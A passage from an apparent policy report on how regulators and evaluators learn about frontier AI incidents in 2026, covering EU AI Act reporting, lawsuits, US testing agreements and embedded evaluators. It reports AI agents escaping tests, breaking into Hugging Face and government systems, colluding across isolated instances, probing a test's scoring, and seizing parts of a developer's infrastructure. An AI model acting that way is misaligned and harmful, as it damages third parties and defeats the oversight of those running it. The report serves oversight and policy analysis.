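Virkkunen had legal powers over every major developer, but she admitted that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. By then the reporting duty was 15 months old, the Commission had been able to enforce it for three months, and both companies had been filing reports.

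According to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, companies often disclosed break-outs weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. News of an incident could therefore pass from a researcher to a journalist and then to the Commission without any help from the developer.

The law is only partly to blame for this. A reporting duty produces a separate account of each incident, so someone has to ask for the total. The Commission didn't ask until almost 14 weeks after its powers began, even though the incidents were front-page news when those powers took effect. It also asked only two companies, although Virkkunen said that others had had incidents.

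If the Commission asks only for incidents a developer already knows about, it will miss those the developer has overlooked. Anthropic's review uncovered such incidents, which supports Virkkunen's remark that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The Commission would learn more if it also asked how the company had searched for incidents, which logs it had examined and how far back it had looked. Those questions concern a developer's monitoring, so the Commission could connect them to the duty to keep track of serious incidents.

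The AI Office has started to compile the information it has, and on 16 November it presented an overview of recent developments, including incidents, to the Advisory Forum, a group of outside organisations that advises the Commission on the Act. Meanwhile, several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders in an open letter to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. According to Uuk, they objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations.

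The Commission seems to accept part of this criticism. In September it said it was building its own secure test environments for examining advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment. It would not say which models it hoped to test.

### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

The incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts the testing and development of models before they reach the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the most consequential AI security incident to date probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. TNW reports that, according to OpenAI, the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released. If Küsters is right, OpenAI reported the attack to the Commission voluntarily.

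According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official says that the Act's rules do not apply during testing, but that they do apply if an escape affects the EU market, as the one at Hugging Face did.

This is sensible policy, but it is harder to find in the text of the Act. An agent that breaks into someone's servers does not place a model on the market. The official could rely instead on the exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as the temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data. An unplanned escape does not fit that definition well. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the exception applies to an escape, and that lawmakers and legal experts have been debating whether the Act needs an update.

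The argument for applying the Act is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model that took part in the attack. Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this model is a released product, available in Europe, and that OpenAI therefore has a duty to secure it and report serious incidents. The exemption ends when a model goes on the market. A developer cannot regain it by running the model in a laboratory, because the developer's duties last for the model's whole life cycle.

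OpenAI could still argue that the exemption covered GPT-5.6 when the attack began, if the model was not yet on sale. DW reports that it launched in July, and the date is easy to check. OpenAI could also argue that the unreleased model caused the harm and that Sol's contribution alone was not a serious incident. That argument is weaker, because the Act counts harm that a malfunction causes indirectly.

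The same analysis would have to be done separately for Anthropic. According to Anadolu Agency, its incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic has supplied Mythos 5 to selected users, but it released the model only in June and the tests went back to April, so some of the runs may have come before release and others after it.

So far the dispute has made little practical difference, because both companies reported their incidents anyway. It would matter if the Commission wanted to fine a company for a late report, or if a less cooperative developer stayed silent. It could also affect the November questions, because a company might refuse to discuss a test of an unreleased model by arguing that no duty applied. The company would have more trouble refusing to explain how it had changed its safety practices, because those practices also protect the models it sells in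 Europe.

### What METR learned with OpenAI's permission

The most detailed outside account of the attack came from METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI allowed to investigate. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended and two days after the Commission sent its first letters.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Early reports had described a single misbehaving agent, which a regulator might address by asking the developer to monitor each agent more carefully. After METR's report, the regulator would also have to ask whether anyone was monitoring what the agents did together.

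METR also examined why the agents attacked. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked, and that stealing the answers was not their primary aim. Hardwareluxx, however, states that they were trying to find the solutions to their test. Investigators need the agents' reasoning and messages to tell these aims apart. Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, but a victim's records mostly cover what an intruder did on the victim's own systems.

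Those records are still valuable because they do not come from the developer. The Digital SME Alliance complained in July that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it. METR's access only partly solved this problem, because OpenAI decided whether to grant it and supplied the material. An investigator could compare that material with Hugging Face's reconstruction to check whether anything was missing. It is not publicly known whether the Commission has done this or asked Hugging Face for its records.

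METR's success supports voluntary access, at least for a single, famous incident. OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate, since the attack was already public and the company's reputation was suffering. But investigating one attack does not reveal how many others there were, and METR had no power to demand a list. OpenAI has since agreed to let METR and three other evaluators do further assessments inside the company, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

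### Australia finds out in September

On 10 September, OpenAI told Australia that OpenAI agents had hacked an Australian government website in June, more than ten weeks earlier.

It is not publicly known when OpenAI discovered the breach, so it is unclear how slow the company was to tell Australia. If OpenAI discovered it only in early September, while reviewing old tests, it may have told Australia promptly, but its monitoring had missed an attack on a government for over two months. If OpenAI had known since July, it delayed telling the Australian government about an attack on the government's own systems.

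Either way, the warning came too late to help much elsewhere. The Australian breach happened before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI or the Australian authorities had noticed it at the time and traced it to a test, OpenAI would have had a reason to stop or secure its tests before July.

Testing by a government institute would not have revealed the Australian breach, because the agents were working for OpenAI. An incident report to a foreign regulator, such as the EU's AI Office, might have revealed it, but only if that regulator shared the report with Australia. The victim of the next attack may be in a country with no reporting law.

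### California's count of 80

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. He accused the company of misleading the public and endangering it by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models it was testing were dangerous and should have known the test environment was flawed. No court has yet examined the allegations.

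Bonta's office says in the lawsuit that the attack on Hugging Face was one of at least 80 incidents, a figure the Commission had asked for ten days earlier. The office alleges that agents also gained access to databases of software code and to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and that some took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to the attorney general's office, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. California did not discover the incidents through its own tests or searches, and it lacks the information needed to check the company's total.

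Bonta also had legal powers. He opened a formal investigation in September and later that month served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. According to the complaint, the company responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. Those copies described only some of the incidents, and only in general terms. If this account is fair, California learned little from the subpoena beyond what METR already knew or newspapers had already reported.

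OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. He pointed to OpenAI's technical report, an independent report it commissioned, and its notices to affected organisations. He also said that every major AI company had encountered the problem and that the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out. The incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere partly support this, but it does not explain why the state's questions about the other incidents remain unanswered.

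Bonta's office uses the figure of 80 both for cyber incidents and for occasions when OpenAI lost control of its agents, which need not be the same. An agent might ignore its instructions without attacking anyone, and a single loss of control might lead to several attacks. Neither category matches the EU's definition of a serious incident, which requires a particular kind of harm. OpenAI could therefore report far fewer serious incidents to the Commission without contradicting what it told California. To compare the two figures, officials would need a list with the date, model, target and consequences of each incident.

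Like California, Alabama has used compulsory powers. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, the day the Commission sent its first letters. The subpoena followed a joint letter from several states earlier that month, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026). The state inquiries may produce more than the EU's, because prosecutors can concentrate on one company and one set of events, while the AI Office was writing to more than 30 companies about subjects ranging from theft to copyright.

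The lawsuit also gives California another way to get information after the thin reply to its subpoena. In civil proceedings, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and ask the judge to enforce the demand. If the AI Office received a similar reply, it would have to threaten a fine or order access to a model, and OpenAI could argue in either case that the Act does not apply to its tests. Bonta's claims rest on consumer protection and public nuisance law, so they do not depend on whether a model was on the market when it attacked.

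## The US centre's voluntary testing agreements

The attorneys general of California and Alabama have used subpoenas to find out about OpenAI's agents, but the federal government learns about frontier models mostly through voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to research and testing with the US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. The centre later renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta was then the most prominent American developer without an agreement.

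### What the developers agreed to

The centre may test a model before and after its release, and may research it with the developer. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to lend the centre versions of their models with few or no safeguards, and Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

CAISI, as the centre was then called, announced in May that the agreements also support testing in classified settings and evaluators from other parts of government can take part. This is useful for assessing dangers such as nuclear weapons, because an evaluator may need classified information to judge whether a model's answer would work, and cannot enter that information into a system that people without clearance can read.

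By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. That is a respectable number for a small body, but it does not show how long the centre had with each model or how thoroughly it tested them.

Earlier government tests seem to have relied heavily on the developers. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former federal official who said that intelligence agencies used to get "a lot of hand holding" from companies, which explained what they expected a model to do. The official said that the government now felt ready to examine a model without such help.

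The arrangement suits developers because they get a free security review from people who may know things their own staff do not, and the centre cannot order them to change anything. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the May agreements, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

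Outsiders have less information about these agreements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that later in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump postponed an order on testing a few hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, because he "didn't like certain aspects of it". The draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model before its release. The order he signed on 2 June cut this to "up to" 30 days. David Sacks, an investor who advised Trump on AI, called the change a "game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

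Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, the National Security Agency (NSA) works with the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified tests of hacking ability and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which handles electronic espionage and protects government networks, decides which models meet the threshold. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is likely to qualify, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days. The government and the developer jointly choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

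The 30 days end when the developer plans to share the model with those partners, and that may be well before the public can use it. Under these terms, the government could have had Mythos Preview for 30 days before Apple or Microsoft received it.

Developers can decline at every step. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that assurance covers only the order's own testing provisions. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, an action developers would have reason to consider when deciding whether to volunteer a model.

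The process is also narrower than the centre's agreements, because the classified tests cover only hacking. Sacks wrote that officials intended the order to apply to models that represent a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities, not to minor updates. Someone has to test a model to find out whether it meets that description, and several minor updates can add up to a step-change.

Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for funding, assess the models, while the agencies still make the final decision. This would take time,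 which is scarce in a 30-day window, but a second assessment would be valuable because the first relies on a secret test.

The administration had 60 days to design the voluntary framework and finished it by the beginning of August, but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public did not know what standards the government was asking developers to meet. Neither the developers nor the administration had to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one had taken place. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra when its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it to Axios. He called the process "productive".

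The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged the White House to release the framework. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), a group of US senators had already asked the administration in August to explain how it judged whether a model was dangerous. They wanted an unclassified answer but would accept a classified annex. This division seems sensible because developers and the public could know the procedure and the general standard while the NSA kept its test questions secret.

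### Money, leadership and independence

The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer had earlier put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million and AISI's at almost six times as much. The two accounts are compatible because Transformer's figure for the centre includes half of a $10 million government loan that it can spend over two years. AISI also has more than three times as many staff, and the extra £120 million the British government has announced for it will widen the gap.

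Skilled people cost far more than running the tests. Technical staff at the leading companies can earn seven-figure pay, and at that rate $10 million would employ at most ten of them. The centre nevertheless has a strong technical reputation. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

The centre has struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, noted that many people blamed the removal on the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting director since then, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

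The centre's new name apparently comes from a late-September executive order directing federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one, so the name change did not by itself alter the centre's work.

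A change in who supervises the centre's staff may matter more. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a report by The Information carried in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

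Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings that the technology industry disliked, though nobody has produced an example of this. Supporters of the move hope that the centre will gain influence and money. It plainly needs influence, because even independent test results are of little use if nobody with authority reads them. Transformer reports that the centre had only a peripheral part in the decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the company took it offline, but the outcome depended on a struggle among Trump's advisers.

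### What unpublished findings are worth

In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) attributes the instruction to Cairncross and other officials and describes it as a pause until the June order took effect. But the framework was finished by early August, and the Associated Press was still reporting in November that publication had stopped.

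During the halt, the centre still published a joint test with AISI on 23 July and updated it in August. Even before the halt, it had not published all its evaluations. The Standing counts the centre's 40 evaluations as published, but the centre described them only as completed, and some were of models that were not yet public.

Findings can be useful even if they aren't published. The centre can tell a developer about a weakness in time to fix it before release. Ministers and generals can use findings to prepare their own networks. Allies can also receive results privately, and the centre has a memorandum of understanding with AISI on sharing research and testing. A British official who sees a secret American report may be better informed than one who has to wait for a public summary.

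The public and most allies get much less information. In *CAISI Letter*, an appeal to Cairncross and Kratsios, Republican senator Budd (2026) argues that open findings help other researchers build on the work and businesses avoid insecure models. A hospital choosing between two models cannot use test results it has not seen. A European cybersecurity agency without a sharing agreement is in the same position, whereas in April it could at least read AISI's findings on Mythos Preview.

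Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Readers of AISI's report on Zero Energy could take into account the set-up error it disclosed. If the centre makes such an error in a secret test, only the few people who see the report can notice it. A published record would also make political interference easier to detect.

Secrecy can also hide good work. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities but the US centre with none. The centre may have found fewer, or its findings may have been classified. Because outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, it is harder for the centre to persuade Congress that it deserves more money.

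There are still good reasons to keep some findings secret. A hacking test loses its value once developers know the questions. A detailed report may describe flaws in software that nobody has repaired yet. A foreign intelligence service may also learn from it which model is most worth stealing, and Budd himself acknowledges the danger of theft. Developers may be more willing to lend an unreleased model if they trust the government not to discuss it.

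The Associated Press compares testing AI models with testing cars. American safety officials crash cars into walls and publish the data. The comparison supports publishing AI test results only up to a point, because a precise account of how a model broke into a network might help an attacker, whereas crash data do not help anyone cause a crash.

These reasons mostly justify withholding details or delaying a report, and are weaker grounds for withholding a result such as the share of attacks that a model completed. AISI publishes such figures without publishing its test questions, and OpenAI still cooperates with it. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out forbidden attacks in a simulation, and OpenAI still gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The case for complete secrecy is strongest for biological and nuclear weapons, where even a general statement about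 what a model gets right could guide someone trying to build one.

### Models that anyone can download

Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's consent or a legal power, because anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. Evaluators can test such a model for as long as they like, retrain it and examine its internal workings, and the developer cannot withdraw it or see their queries. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this method covers some developers that have no agreement with the US centre or AISI.

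The US centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025, which Budd cites for its findings on security vulnerabilities. That November it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. In April 2026 the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro using nine public benchmarks and an unpublished test that required it to port command-line tools from one programming language to another.

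UK AISI asked in July how long defenders have before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, with ten runs per model.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated attack it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It considers the simulated attack weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. When AISI made the estimate, no open-weight model had yet matched the sudden improvement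 that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April, so the gap could widen again.

A full run of the simulated attack cost only about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker would pay the same. The models' safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI just repeated the request.

The US centre and AISI then jointly tested Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They published the report a week after Moonshot released the model and before it was due to release the weights. They could run only a few tests because of how the model was hosted, so they could not yet examine it as fully as open weights permit.

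On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts. In a separate set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target. The best American models did so in 20 of the 41 on average, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Still, Kimi K3's one success in the simulation shows that a model whose weights Moonshot planned to give away could take over a small, poorly defended network.

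According to Khanna, Kimi K3 got out of a test environment and onto the internet in August, during a third party's tests. The joint assessment had measured how well the model could hack when told to, which doesn't show whether it stays within its limits.

Khanna was also concerned that, according to press reports, the centre's newest evaluations no longer included findings on whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions. Under Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, the centre was to study this question and publish its findings "as appropriate". Anyone can ask a downloaded model political questions, so independent researchers could fill this gap far more easily than they could replace a classified test of an unreleased model.

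Testing a downloaded model has limits. It starts after the weights are public, which is too late to stop others from copying them, and the weights come without the developer's records. AISI could say how far the open models lagged only because it had also tested closed ones, which required their developers' cooperation. If American developers stopped giving AISI access to their models, it could still measure what Chinese open-weight models can do, but it would gradually lose its best standard of comparison.

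### Bills that would make testing compulsory

Congress has never passed a law establishing the US centre, so a president could close it or change its purpose. Several proposals would give it a firmer legal basis. Transformer reports that one of them, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would also raise its funding to $20 million, the most House rules allowed its sponsors to seek. Others would go further by requiring developers to submit to testing or hand over information.

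| Proposal | Testing | Information from developers | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA review before release | Training, safety tests and deployment plans | Introduced in November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits and continuing safety assessments | Incident reports | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | Continuous testing by government and outside groups | Incident reports and public disclosure of risks | Principles only, October 2026 |
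| Great American AI Act | $100 million a year for the US centre to evaluate AI systems | Incident reports | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

The American AI Security Act comes closest to combining legal powers to demand information with hands-on testing. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to supply information about its training, their own safety tests and their deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

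The NSA would have 30 days from receiving a model to review it, and could extend the review once by another 30 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

That last rule protects developers from an agency that never reaches a decision, but it makes the NSA's staffing critical. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released five models between them. If the law had covered all five, the NSA would have had to review them at nearly the same time, along with models from other developers. An understaffed agency would have to let some models through unexamined or write hasty recommendations.

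A review before release would also miss some of the dangers that appeared in 2026. OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so there might have been nothing to review. The FRONTIER Act would deal better with unreleased models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend even a developer's internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would also require incident reports, which could alert the Secretary to such a risk.

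Gottheimer argues that outside testers cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would use both government and outside testers. A committee aide said in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that testing whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside groups might be well suited to testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape. This division is reasonable, and the outside groups' results would be easier to publish.

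The government could also pressure developers without a general testing law. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring developers to pass a security review to win government contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. A developer that wanted no federal business could still refuse the review.

In the November 2026 elections the Democrats won majorities in Congress, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier model safety laws, but considers the scope and timing of those laws uncertain because a Republican remains president. The American AI Security Act is unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it does not, its sponsors would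 have to reintroduce it.

Trump could veto the bill, which would create the kind of compulsory review his June order expressly avoided. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the bill would need the support of many more Republicans like Lawler. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, but he also wants a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. The draft Great American AI Act lost the support of most Democrats because of a provision overriding state laws, so the parties could still fail to pass a law even if they agreed on compulsory testing.

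## Evaluators placed inside the developers

While Congress debates compulsory testing, developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The European Commission uses the term embedded evaluation for arrangements that give qualified outsiders "employee-like access" to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. An embedded evaluator can run a test, look up what happened when the company ran the same test, and ask the person in charge why any results differ. The approach combines hands-on testing with access to the kind of records a government would otherwise have to demand.

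So far the evaluators are non-profits and private firms, and developers admit them voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators in an essay dated 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its new assessments also support its commitments under that accord.

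### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and with Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce gives its own terms in full in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

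| Assessor | Question | What it may see | Time and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; test results; monitoring systems; flagged behaviour | Four months; two reports, which OpenAI may redact |
| METR | How did the model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records | A further assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on agreement about its scope |
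| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour? | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; selected tests; many transcripts | Six weeks from early December; one report, which OpenAI may redact |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

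(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success.)

Transluce may read the models' raw chains of thought and use some of its own tests. OpenAI decides whether to give it more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because an internal model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the agreement does not provide for sharing them with a government.

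Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo can still use the conversations to decide where to look, but OpenAI selects the employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with other employees who approach its team, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

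Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read employees' messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027, which should show whether OpenAI meant the pilot as a first step.

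thezvi welcomes the four projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A regulator would particularly want to know that. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms, saying that they made it easy for the company to keep things hidden.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years under the agreement of 18 September. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that evaluators were to watch models in training, talk to employees and verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments.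 Of these tasks, only the last is missing from OpenAI's programme, though Anthropic said the details of its own were "still being worked out".

The agreement with METR went further. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It withheld customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture.

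METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing what they cover. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published.

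METR was the only evaluator with this level of access when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise than OpenAI has, but with only one organisation.

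Anthropic compared METR to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison fits METR's daily work better than its legal position, because a bank inspector works for an authority that can order changes, and the bank cannot remove the inspector.

### What METR found with access to Anthropic's data

METR had already spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw data on training and computing power and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began before the commitment to embedded evaluators and was separate, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The study is still the best public example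 of what such access can reveal.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty.

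Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The two figures are compatible, since 1.7 lies within METR's interval, but only someone with inside access could have produced METR's. METR also saw informal Slack polls in which employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. It treated these polls as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

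Access to internal data, including a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report, also let METR check one of the company's safety judgements in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. A regulator with only the public report would have had much less evidence for questioning Anthropic's judgement about that threshold.

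### How much access an assessment needs

METR's work suggests that deep access is valuable, but it does not show how much was necessary. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure this by simulating auditors with different levels of access to the model's internals, amounts of data (how many questions the auditor could ask) and computing power.

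Each simulated auditor was a probe, a small neural network that learned from labelled examples to carry out one audit task. Goyal and colleagues measured computing power as the number of parameters in the probe. They ran each combination of resources 64 times and tested the probe on examples it had not seen. If two combinations did equally well, one resource could substitute for another.

The first level of access covered the model's final answer. The next level added the scores or probabilities behind the answer, and further levels added the model's hidden layers (the successive stages of its internal computation), starting with the one nearest the output.

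One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If a lending model gives applicants in one group an average approval score of 0.60 and those in the other 0.45, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and used probes with between 4 and 100 questions. With larger probes, more questions reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends on the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it by collecting enough of them.

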